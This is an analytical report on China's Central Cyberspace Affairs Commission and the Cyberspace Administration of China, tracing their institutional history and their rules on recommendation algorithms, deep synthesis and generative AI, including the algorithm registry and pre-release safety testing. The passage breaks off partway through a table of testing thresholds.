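# China's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and its role in governing AI

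## How the commission was formed and how it works with the Cyberspace Administration

The Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网络安全和信息化委员会) is the Chinese Communist Party body that sets policy for the internet, cybersecurity and digital development. It began in 2014 as a lower-ranking "leading group" and became a commission in March 2018. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, was its first chair. Cai Qi, who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making group, has reportedly chaired it since the first half of 2023, although the party has not announced the change. The commission's office also has a government name, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and under that name it has written and enforced most of China's binding rules on artificial intelligence.

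Formally, a party commission directly oversees the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The commission's influence on the AI rules is harder to establish because the commission works almost entirely in private, while the administration, which serves as its office, issues regulations and fines companies publicly.

China's government consists of the State Council, which is a cabinet under the premier, and the ministries below it. The party stands above both. The CCP Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) claims for the party "overall leadership over all areas of endeavor in every part of the country". Party bodies set the political line and ministries carry it out. The same pattern holds in the provinces and cities, where a local cyberspace office answers to the local party committee. State agencies mostly deal with regulatory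 problems, while party organs give priority to the party's long-term hold on power.

### From an internet office to a party commission

Before 2011, no single agency ran China's internet policy. Nabil Alsabah of MERICS, a German research institute on China, counted 15 party and state authorities sharing responsibility for it. *Information control 2.0* (Alsabah, 2016) reports that Xi once compared the situation to a sea under nine dragons. Writing for Australia's Lowy Institute in 2018, Smith and Logan put the number at more than 20 agencies since China first connected to the internet in 1994, including the State Tobacco Monopoly Bureau.

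In May 2011, the State Council's General Office created the State Internet Information Office, the first attempt to coordinate the many agencies that policed online content. The new office was also meant to investigate and punish websites that broke the rules. It sat inside the State Council Information Office, which was the government name for the party's External Propaganda Office, so it was part of the propaganda system from the start. Jamie Horsley, a scholar of Chinese law, traces this history in *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

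The Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatization, a new party body, held its first meeting in February 2014. (Informatization is the Chinese policy term for spreading digital technology through the economy and government.) A leading group is a party body of senior officials that coordinates policy across ministries, and the party has often used such groups as a temporary way around bureaucratic quarrels. Xi chaired the group, with Premier Li Keqiang and Liu Yunshan, the senior leader for propaganda, as his deputies. The internet office became the group's general office. Alsabah points out that the office's director, Lu Wei, had answered to the head of the State Council Information Office and now answered to Xi.

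The state side followed in August 2014, when the State Council authorised a "re-organized" internet office to manage online content and enforce the law on it. The office kept its Chinese name, 国家互联网信息办公室, but took a new English one, the Cyberspace Administration of China. *Cyber China* (Creemers, 2017) describes the changes of Xi's first two years as a thorough reconfiguration of internet governance that put digital technology at the centre of propaganda and social control work.

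The new agency was good at censorship but weak at nearly everything else. In 2016, Alsabah found that it was mostly advertising for people with at least two years of propaganda experience. Industrial policy for information technology remained with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), cybercrime with the Ministry of Public Security, and the "Internet Plus" programme with the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. Alsabah found that the CAC did little on artificial intelligence, big data and robotics beyond posting reports on its website.

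The leading group met irregularly and its office never had enough resources, according to DigiChina's 2018 analysis *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*. Rivalry with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security delayed the detailed rules that the 2017 Cybersecurity Law needed. In December 2017, a report to the national legislature on the law's implementation harshly criticised the CAC. By then, a corruption case had ended Lu's career.

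The Central Committee's plan of March 2018 turned this leading group and three others, on reform, the economy and foreign affairs, into commissions. The stated purpose was to strengthen decision-making and coordination. The new commissions became responsible for "top-level design" in their fields and for making sure others carried it out. The upgrade had some substance, since the commission's office took over the National Computer Network and Information Security Management Center from MIIT. The center develops tools for the censorship system known as the Great Firewall.

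DigiChina's analysts expected the commission to be more permanent than the leading group, with more staff of its own and more influence relative to the ministries. They also expected mandates to keep overlapping, with MIIT remaining responsible for telecommunications infrastructure and industrial standards. Smith and Logan, writing a few months later, were more doubtful that a higher rank alone could settle decades of infighting.

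### Who sits on the commission, and who runs its office

The fullest public list of members dates from February 2014, when the Chinese news site Guancha published 22 names. Besides Xi and the two deputies, the list included the party's head of propaganda and the heads of the Central Committee's General Office, its policy research office and the party commission that oversees police and courts. Vice-Premier Ma Kai and the State Council's secretary-general were also members. Two generals represented the military, and Zhou Xiaochuan represented the central bank. The NDRC, the broadcasting regulator and seven ministries (public security, foreign affairs, education, science and technology, finance, industry and information technology, and culture) each had a seat, and Lu Wei held the remaining one.

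Nine years later, in 2023, six agencies joined the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in issuing its main AI regulation, the interim measures on generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). They were the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. All six, or their direct predecessors, had a member on the 2014 list. Wang Zhigang, who signed the measures for the science ministry, was on that list himself. The commission is therefore a natural place for these agencies to settle their differences over AI, though the overlap does not show that they used it for that.

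Only parts of the commission's membership have been made public since 2014. Reports of a national conference in April 2018 named Xi as chair of the new commission, with Li Keqiang and the party theorist Wang Huning as vice-chairs. In June 2022 the CAC published some 30 names after a meeting on "online civilization", but the list mixed the commission's members with those of another party commission without distinguishing them. Rogier Creemers, the Leiden University scholar who wrote *Cyber China*, told Kuo in *In a League of Its Own* (2023) that the commission brings together the heads of all important party and state bodies, along with the central bank. His description matches the 2014 pattern but does not name the members.

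Horsley wrote that, as of August 2022, no meeting of the commission had been reported since the upgrade, and the same appears to be true up to December 2026. Provincial cyberspace commissions do publicise their meetings. Henan's party secretary chaired a meeting of that province's commission on 15 September 2026. *省委网络安全和信息化委员会会议召开* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes who attended, which departments reported and what the secretary asked for, including better protection against the security risks of AI applications. The central commission may well meet just as often without outsiders learning the agenda or outcome.

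More is known about the commission's office. Zhuang Rongwen, a former deputy director, has run it since August 2018. Smith and Logan describe Zhuang as an ally of Xi's from Xi's time as governor of Fujian province. On 20 September 2026, the State Council appointed Zhang Yongjun a deputy director in place of Niu Yibing, according to Xinhua's *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026). Zhang came from within the office. The US-China Business Council's *Cyberspace Administration of China/ Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission* (2021) lists Zhang as head of the bureau that supervises law enforcement.

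That directory also shows roughly how the organisation had grown. Alsabah identified at least nine offices and three subordinate centres in 2016. By April 2021 the Council listed 14 bureaus and eight affiliated institutions, including an in-house think tank, the national cyber emergency response team and a centre for public complaints about illegal content.

### One institution with two nameplates

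In China, one organisation can carry both a party name and a state name, an arrangement known as "one institution with two nameplates". The State Council applied this formula to the CAC in a notice of 22 March 2018, which was a bulleted list of the bodies in the State Council system. It listed the CAC under the heading for State Council offices, but without a bullet. In a note beside the name, it described the CAC and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as a single institution, classed among those directly under the party's Central Committee.

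Horsley concludes that, formally, the CAC does not seem to be an administrative agency, even when it does an agency's work. The arrangement outlasted the next round of reform. In March 2023 the State Council issued a new circular on its agencies, listed in the contents of its *State Council Gazette Issue No.9 Serial No.1800* (2023). That December, NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) still marked the CAC as "same as" the commission's office, meaning that the two are one organisation. The chart uses a different label for bodies such as the State Council Information Office, whose functions a party department performs.

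Which name goes on a document depends on the kind of act.

| Name | What happens under it |
|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Policy documents, sometimes jointly with state agencies; final approval in cybersecurity reviews |
| Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Party meetings and political study; some opinions and notices |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Binding rules, orders to companies, fines, meetings with foreign partners |

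The CAC passed the generative AI measures at one of its own office meetings on 23 May 2023, and Zhuang signed them as director of the state body.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gets its legal powers from a 2014 State Council authorisation and three later statutes. The Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, put it in charge of planning and coordinating cybersecurity work among the ministries, including security reviews. The Data Security Law of 2021 added the coordination of online data security and a role in regulating exports of important data. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, added overall supervision of personal information protection. Horsley notes that these statutes refer to the CAC and "State Council departments", not "other State Council departments", which suggests that the drafters did not consider the CAC one of them.

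The exact legal rank of the CAC's own rules is also unclear. Since 2017 the CAC has issued what it calls departmental rules, a category that State Council agencies make and that binds the public under China's Legislation Law. But the Personal Information Protection Law refers to "CAC provisions" where a Chinese statute would usually use "rules". Horsley suggests that these provisions could one day become a separate category of legislation. The CAC's AI rules take the same form, so their rank is uncertain too, though nothing suggests that companies feel free to ignore them.

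### Rules and fines without an agency's duties

Horsley's main complaint is that the CAC makes rules, grants licences and punishes companies as a state agency does, but escapes much of the accountability that Chinese law requires of state agencies.

As of August 2022, the CAC had not released the document that normally sets out an agency's duties, structure and staffing. It had published no budget, no agenda of planned rules and no annual report under China's open government information regulations, and its website offered no channel for requesting information. The CAC's party status does not fully explain this lack of disclosure. After the 2018 reforms, the State Council told the party's propaganda department that merged bodies should, in principle, count as administrative organs when they perform statutory functions in their own name. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection,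 which is also a party office that operates under a state name, publishes information reports.

A company that has a dispute with an ordinary Chinese regulator can ask for administrative reconsideration or go to court. The CAC's website instead offered two remedies, a complaint about breaches of party discipline or a letter to the director's mailbox. Horsley found no case against the CAC at the central level, and courts had not settled whether its local counterparts could be sued. In 2019 a court held that the Harbin office was not an administrative organ that could be sued. A year later the Shanghai office was sued and won on other grounds, apparently without raising that argument.

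There is also a fair amount of evidence on the other side, much of it from Horsley too. The CAC generally publishes its draft rules for 30 days of comment, though sometimes for less, and collects many of the comments through the Ministry of Justice's central platform. It also cites the legal basis for its rules. The generative AI measures, for instance, open by naming the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific and technological progress. The CAC's older procedures for punishing content violations provide for hearings and state that the CAC and its branches are open to appeals and lawsuits. The CAC has also released enforcement figures. According to its report for 2024, as cited in Mok's *How China Governs Its Internet and Plans to Export Its Model* (2025), officials summoned 11,159 websites and platforms for talks, issued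 warnings or penalties to 4,046 and ordered 10,946 illegal sites to close.

Most of this evidence concerns how the CAC makes rules, so it is a weaker answer to Horsley's complaint about what someone can do after the CAC has ruled against them. A comment period does not help a company that has already been fined, and a national total of penalties does not explain any individual penalty. The best counter-evidence is the provision for hearings and lawsuits, but the CAC wrote it before 2018 for online content. By 2022 the CAC had not updated it to match the stronger rights in the revised Administrative Punishment Law, and it is unclear whether the provision covers data security or other newer fields.

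Horsley's observation that the party identity comes first still holds, though some of the findings on budgets, disclosure and appeals, which describe August 2022, may be out of date. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *中央网信办召开全国网信系统学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神宣讲活动视频动员会* (2026), a notice of 5 November about a political study campaign, lists Zhuang's posts in the order Horsley recorded: deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department, director of the commission's office, director of the CAC. It also lists the deputies' party posts first. Later that month the CAC's site carried a report from its Hainan counterpart, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *海南省委网信办召开会议传达学习党的二十届五中全会精神* (2026), in which provincial officials described cyberspace departments as political organs first. Such language is routine for a party meeting, but it fits poorly with the idea of a state regulator that acts independently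 of its party half, and in Horsley's view the CAC's legal status depends on that independence.

### The DiDi review

The CAC's first cybersecurity review, of the ride-hailing company DiDi Global, made these questions matter to foreign investors. The CAC opened the review on 2 July 2021, two days after DiDi raised US$4.4 billion in a share sale in New York. It cited unspecified risks to data and national security and stopped DiDi from registering new users. Soon afterwards it ordered app stores in China to remove DiDi's apps for illegally collecting personal information.

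It was unclear whether the CAC had the power to do this. The rules at the time provided for reviews when a company bought or installed products and services that might endanger cybersecurity, and a foreign share sale did not obviously qualify. On 10 July, eight days after the review began, the CAC published a draft revision of the rules that would require a review before certain companies holding the data of more than a million people could list abroad. It issued the draft alone, although it had written the original measures with other regulators and the Cybersecurity Law called for regulators to work jointly.

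The review was supposed to take 45 days, or up to three and a half months if contested, but it took more than a year. In July 2022 the CAC fined DiDi US$1.2 billion for violating the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. In a published question-and-answer text, an unnamed official listed many of the company's offences but did not explain what had prompted the review. The CAC withheld the full decision on national security grounds, so other companies could not learn from it what was allowed. Two more firms came under review shortly after DiDi, but the CAC announced no result for either. The companies reported that they had corrected unspecified problems.

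DiDi may have angered the regulator by going ahead after being asked to wait, and Horsley thinks politics may have mattered more than data security. When the CAC acted against DiDi in July 2021, it had the backing of recent party policy, which called for closer scrutiny of data crossing the border. The rule that would have authorised the action came only later.

The Cybersecurity Review Measures, which the CAC issued with other authorities, put these reviews under the commission's leadership and give it a role in final approval. Published regulations rarely give the party commission itself a part in decisions about individual companies. While the decision on DiDi remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the commission's members discussed the case, changed the outcome or simply approved what their office had prepared.

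## The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, 2017 to January 2023

The CAC's first AI rules grew out of a dispute over who chooses the news. By 2016 the most popular news app in China was Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), made by the company ByteDance. Toutiao used algorithms instead of editors to pick stories that matched each reader's interests. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app was a neutral platform, did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, replied that month that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, follows the argument from there to the finished rules in *Tracing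 the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024).

The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but no one at Toutiao filled that role. Sheehan considers this the core of the party's objection, although the app also had problems with vulgar content, copyright and deceptive medical advertising. In September 2017 the *People's Daily* website attacked recommendation algorithms in three articles on consecutive days. The CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers that December, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of the app for three weeks. Zhang apologised and promised to bring the algorithms into line with national values.

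Face-swapping became an issue a year later. In February 2019 an internet user called "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip spread so fast and annoyed so many people that its maker withdrew it within two days. By April, legislators had proposed a ban on such forgeries in the civil code. In August a face-swapping app, Zao, reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days of its release. The CAC responded before the end of the year with two sets of rules. One required labels on fabricated audio and video, and the other required platforms to promote "positive" information through their recommendation systems. Both were vague about what companies had to do. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of matters to regulate by 2025.

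### The recommendation algorithm provisions

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft provisions on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021, and the final version took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to personalise, rank, filter or generate information, or to dispatch work. They do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The CAC published a commentary that presented them as the first legal rules of their kind in the world.

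The longest chapter is about content. Article 6 of the final text, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting and politically acceptable material. Article 11 applies this to home pages, hot-search lists and pop-up windows, where companies must be able to intervene manually and must display information that fits mainstream values. Providers must also maintain a database for recognising illegal and harmful material. When they find something illegal, they must stop its spread, keep records and report it. Article 14 forbids companies to manipulate hot-search lists to influence public opinion, although Article 11 requires them to promote the party's preferred content on those same lists.

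The rules on recommendation algorithms require a provider to tell users that it uses such an algorithm and to publish the basic principles behind it. The provider must offer either recommendations that ignore personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and it must let users delete the tags it uses to profile them. If an algorithm has a major effect on someone's rights or interests, the provider must give that person an explanation.

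Other articles bar sellers from using a customer's preferences or buying habits to set unreasonably different prices. Platforms that dispatch work, such as food delivery companies, must protect workers' pay and rest and improve the algorithms that assign orders, calculate pay and set working hours. The rules also set special duties towards minors and older people, including protecting them from online addiction and fraud.

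The August draft gave supervision to the CAC alone (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, 2021). Zhuang Rongwen signed the final version for the CAC on 31 December 2021, alongside the heads of MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer protection. Between the two versions, the drafters added an article against monopolistic conduct, probably at the market regulator's request, and removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags. They also raised the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$16,000), still a tiny fraction of DiDi's fine under other laws.

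### The deep synthesis provisions

"Deep synthesis" is the Chinese regulatory term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC released a draft regulation for it on 28 January 2022. According to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis in Connection with Internet Information* (2023), the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued the final version on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023.

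The operator of a face-swapping app must carry out a security assessment, or hire a professional body to do it, because the app edits faces. The same requirement covers tools that imitate voices, and tools for other content that might affect national security or "the nation's image". Users must prove their identity, for instance with a phone number or identity card, before they can publish anything through the app. The app must also prompt each user to notify the person whose face they are editing and to get that person's separate consent. The full text, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), does not require the operator to check that the person agreed.

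The operator must also review users' inputs and the app's outputs, either with software or by hand. If it finds illegal or "negative" material, it must act on it and report it, and it can warn users or close their accounts. Everything the app produces must carry a technical mark, in effect a digital watermark, that does not interfere with use. Output that might confuse or mislead the public must also carry a conspicuous label, and the provisions list face swaps, imitated voices, human-like text and realistic virtual scenes among the services this covers. Nobody may remove or hide the marks and labels. App stores must check that the service has completed its assessment and filing.

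The draft's labelling duty was wider. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) contains a similar list of services but requires a visible label on all of them, whether or not anyone is likely to be misled. The final version also dropped the draft's scale of fines and left punishment to existing laws.

### How the algorithm registry works

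The recommendation provisions also created the algorithm registry, an online system through which companies file details of their algorithms with the CAC. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", meaning it could sway opinion or move people to act together. The provisions define neither phrase, and at first many companies did not know whether they had to file. The CAC published the first batch of entries in August 2022, including search-engine filters and apps that recommend parenting tips.

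The deep synthesis provisions extended the duty to "technical supporters", companies that supply the technology for someone else's service. They follow the same procedure, as the translation on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, makes explicit. It works like this:

1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it proposes to make public.
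2. The national or provincial cyberspace office has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses the filing and explains why.
3. The provider displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the public entry.
4. The provider reports any later change within 10 working days, and cancels the filing if it closes the service.

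Formally, the office checks only whether the documents are complete, so registration puts an algorithm on record but does not license it. From 2023, however, the CAC treated registration more like a licence for chatbots.

Companies tell the CAC much more than the public can see. Sheehan examined a user manual on the registry's website that includes screenshots of the filing forms. Companies are asked to list all the open-source and "self-built" datasets used in training, and to state whether the input data contains biometric or identity information. The CAC keeps most of this private to protect trade secrets. A public entry contains little more than the basic facts and a short, non-technical description. In its entry, the delivery company Meituan states that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and chooses the longest.

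Neither the provisions nor the manual specifies what the self-assessment must contain, which makes it the least clear part of the system. Sheehan thinks the reports probably follow a 2018 CAC document on security assessments for online services that can influence opinion. Article 8 of the recommendation provisions may also be a guide, since it requires companies to review their algorithms' mechanisms, models, data and results regularly. Regulators may not have been able to do much with such reports at first. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of a meeting at which CAC officials understood so little of ByteDance's algorithms that the company's staff resorted to metaphors.

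### Did the rules come from above or below?

Sheehan (2023) argues in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that Xi and other top leaders did not dictate these rules. Sheehan compares the process to a "policy funnel" with four layers. Events in the economy and society create a problem. Xi's views and party ideology affect how officials understand it. Academics, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue over solutions, and the party and state bureaucracies turn some of these into rules. In practice, the process moves back and forth between the layers. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the general direction and is the final backstop, but does not appear to take part in writing AI regulations.

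The best evidence for this view is a long investigation of delivery work that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. It covered Meituan and Ele.me, which together controlled 98 percent of food delivery. Their algorithms set such short delivery times that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The magazine drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists. The article caused a public outcry, and advisers who worked on the recommendation provisions told Sheehan that the article was the reason for the clause on workers.

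The August 2021 draft already contained this clause, as Article 17, although Sheehan at one point describes it as an addition to the final version. The final text only added specific mention of pay and rest. The CAC had therefore included workers' rights before the other three agencies became signatories, which supports Sheehan's view that the CAC, as the body that monitors online discussion, is unusually sensitive to public anger. The idea reached the draft from the magazine by way of earlier government policy. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and later that month the market regulator and the CAC led seven agencies in issuing guidelines on couriers' rights. Couriers had less success when they organised. Police often detained strike leaders, and early in 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser.

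The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games and film business. In May 2020 its in-house think tank published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unscientific term that stigmatised a useful technology, and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. Sheehan found no earlier use of the term in Chinese state media. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" in December 2020, but by January 2022 the CAC had adopted Tencent's term for its draft. Nobody outside the process knows how this happened. Tencent may have regretted the change, because the CAC also adopted a much broader definition, covering text generation and image enhancement as well as face swaps.

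Outside experts may also have helped inspire the registry. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use, though the Chinese registry covers companies and not the government.

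But there is a good case that the rules were about party control. The original worry about Toutiao came from the party, and the longest chapter of the recommendation provisions still deals with it. *Controlling hearts and minds*, by Qu and Shen in the *South China Morning Post*, presented the crackdown on algorithms as a way to make sure the party was "still boss". The commission's own office also drafted the provisions.

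At a Politburo study session at the *People's Daily* on 25 January 2019, Xi said that mainstream values should steer "algorithms" and called for the correct political direction, guidance of public opinion and values (Xu and Cao, 2019, *Xi urges greater use of new media*, *China Daily*). The Cyberspace Administration of China later used almost the same words in Article 6 of the recommendation provisions and Article 4 of the deep synthesis provisions.

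The speech is good evidence that Xi set the direction, which Sheehan does not dispute. But it came nine months after the CAC had blocked Toutiao, so it cannot have started the campaign. Xi discussed news and propaganda and did not mention couriers, prices or a registry. A top-down reading therefore explains the content rules well, but it explains the rest of the provisions poorly.

The Central Committee's list of December 2020 is harder to interpret. Sheehan sees it as a success for the CAC, which spent three years making itself the regulator for both technologies and then got them onto the party's agenda. The CAC said in the note published with its deep synthesis draft that it was carrying out the Central Committee's decisions. Both accounts could be true, since an agency that lobbied for a task would naturally describe it as an order once it was assigned.

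Even if the order did come from the top, it came from the Central Committee, and the commission is only one of the bodies under it. Sheehan doesn't mention the commission in his description of the drafting process. A bureau of the CAC wrote each draft with outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. The draft went to the CAC's other bureaus, then to the ministries, then to the public, and finally back to the ministries. But most of this took place in private, and Sheehan had to reconstruct it partly from interviews, so he could easily have missed a discussion in the commission.

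### The commission in the documents

The published documents offer a more direct test, because each one identifies the bodies that issued it.

| Document | Date | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| Outline for a rule-of-law-based society | December 2020 | CCP Central Committee |
| Guiding opinions on algorithms | 17 September 2021 | CAC, Central Propaganda Department and seven state agencies |
| National informatization plan | 28 December 2021 | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission |
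| Recommendation algorithm provisions | 31 December 2021 | CAC and three state agencies |
| Deep synthesis provisions | 25 November 2022 | CAC and two state agencies |

Article 3 of both sets of provisions makes the "national cybersecurity and informatization department", the usual legal term for the CAC, responsible for overall coordination. The CAC approved the recommendation provisions at one of its own office meetings, on 16 November 2021, with the agreement of the three other agencies. The party created the commission to coordinate ministries, yet the provisions give that job to the commission's office. The commission may have delegated the work, or it may never have dealt with these rules.

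The guiding opinions of September 2021 set out a three-year programme for governing algorithms, including a filing system. The commission is not among the signatories listed in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), although the opinions needed the cooperation of nine bodies and openly invoked the party's authority. The only party organ listed under a party name is the Central Propaganda Department, where Zhuang is also a deputy head. The opinions repeat a slogan about "positive energy" from Xi's 2019 speech, but the CAC issued them under a state document number.

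The commission did issue the national informatization plan for 2021 to 2025 in its own name, as a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) confirms. The plan runs to 21,000 words in English, according to Creemers, its lead translator, and covers topics from rural broadband to care for the elderly. One passage in DigiChina's *14th Five-Year Plan for National Informatization* calls for the regulation of algorithms, technical standards, security assessments and clear legal responsibility in AI. By the time the commission published the plan, the CAC, which serves as its office, had released its draft provisions four months earlier and had approved the final version at an office meeting, so the commission was endorsing work that was nearly finished. The commission may have given private instructions earlier, but the plan is not evidence that it did.

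The CAC again did not mention the commission in January 2022, when it explained why the deep synthesis rules were necessary and how it had drafted them. Its note, which DigiChina reproduces in Chinese, cited the report of the 2017 party congress and the Central Committee's outline, and described visits to companies and seminars with experts. The omission counts somewhat against a direct role for the commission, because a decision by a body that Xi chaired would have been useful to cite. But this is weak evidence, because the commission publishes so little that the CAC may not have been free to refer to its decisions.

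The party's role is easier to see in enforcement than in the rules themselves, which were state regulations signed by ministers. In April 2022 a campaign began to check whether companies were following the new algorithm rules. The notice announcing it, in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), went to the cyberspace offices of the provincial party committees.

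## The generative AI rules and testing before release, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five days after the CAC finalised its deep synthesis provisions, which it had designed mainly for deepfakes. Sheehan points to two gaps in the provisions: labels do little about the problems of chatbot text, and the provisions applied only to services provided over the internet. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft rules for generative AI that were strict enough to alarm the industry. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, was much milder. It came out that July and took effect on 15 August.

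### What changed between April and July

Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated the April text. The July text is available in English in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The main differences are these:

| Subject | April draft | July measures |
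|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Covers "research, development, and use" of generative AI products | Exempt unless the public in mainland China receives a service |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take "effective measures" to improve these qualities |
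| Prohibited output | Providers prevent a repeat within three months, for instance by retraining | Providers stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Required before any public service | Required only for services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warnings, suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, correction orders and suspension, but no fine |

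The change on accuracy mattered most. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and no developer knew how to prevent this completely. A single false answer could have put a company in breach of the draft, but under the final measures a company can defend itself by showing what it did to reduce errors.

The exemption for research may have partly clarified the draft, whose Chinese wording is ambiguous and could be read leniently as covering developers only when they served the public. The draft wording still worried companies. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), three lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* that the final text greatly reduced the compliance burden during model development. The final text also reassured businesses that wanted to use AI tools internally.

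Other changes made less difference than they seemed to. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the drafters removed a clause making providers responsible for the legality of their training data's sources, but Article 7 still requires data and base models from lawful sources. The drafters also deleted a requirement that users register under their real names, but the deep synthesis provisions already contained a similar one. They dropped a fine of up to about US$14,000, but the much larger fines in the data and cybersecurity laws still applied. Users also lost a protection, because the final text omits the draft's ban on companies profiling them based on what they typed.

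The political limits hardly changed between the draft and the final text. Both versions invoke the "Socialist Core Values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. The final text no longer bans material that "may upset economic order or social order", but it adds a ban on content that harms the nation's image. A new Article 20 lets the CAC call on other bodies to take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

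### Seven signatories and a milder text

The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies, including the NDRC and the science ministry, joined it in signing the final measures. It is hard to infer much from the number alone, because the CAC had also issued its draft rules on recommendation algorithms alone and the final version with three other agencies. According to Sheehan, the CAC does this to win other agencies' support and get their help with enforcement.

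The NDRC and the science ministry signed these rules, though they had signed neither of the two earlier sets. Both have a strong interest in the industry's growth. The final text also has much more than the draft on sharing computing power, opening public data and building AI infrastructure. These changes suggest that agencies responsible for development had gained a say in the rules, though the bargaining took place in private.

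Critics may have persuaded the CAC to soften the draft. In mid-2023 Sheehan described an unusually active debate among scholars, companies and policymakers over the draft's demands, and the Han Kun lawyers credited public comments for the revisions. The clauses that changed were largely the ones that companies would have found hardest to obey. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the official Q&A released with the measures does not mention the criticism.

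The other explanation begins with China's top leaders. Sheehan writes in the 2026 guide *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that ChatGPT exposed an alarming gap with the United States. The leaders, who had just spent two years cracking down on technology companies, reconsidered how to balance control against development. They apparently also asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. In the official question-and-answer text, the Cyberspace Administration of China first justified the measures by citing Xi's call at a Politburo meeting for attention to the development of general AI, an environment that favours innovation, and precautions against risk.

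That meeting took place on 28 April 2023, after the draft had come out and less than four weeks before the CAC approved the measures at its own office meeting. The timing fits, but the remark was probably too general to guide specific changes such as dropping a three-month deadline or exempting internal use. The leadership's change of mood probably explains why the CAC gave way, while the critics' complaints probably explain which provisions it changed. The official text credits Xi and the party's central leadership and does not mention the commission.

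### How a chatbot reaches the public

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to offer a chatbot, built on a language model it trained itself, to the public in mainland China. The interim measures do not apply while only the company's staff use the model, but they do once the public has access. A general chatbot can discuss politics with millions of people, so it almost certainly has the "public opinion properties" that trigger a security assessment and an entry in the algorithm registry. It also has to go through generative AI filing, in which the CAC tests and records a service before release.

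If a company's app simply calls another company's model that is already on file, the local cyberspace office registers the app and the CAC does not have to complete a separate filing.

The Shanghai company first has to test its own model. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC, wrote the tests. Its 2024 guidance, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, told providers to carry out a safety assessment and submit the report when filing. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, built on that guidance and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the numbers:

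| What the tester checks | Minimum test material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
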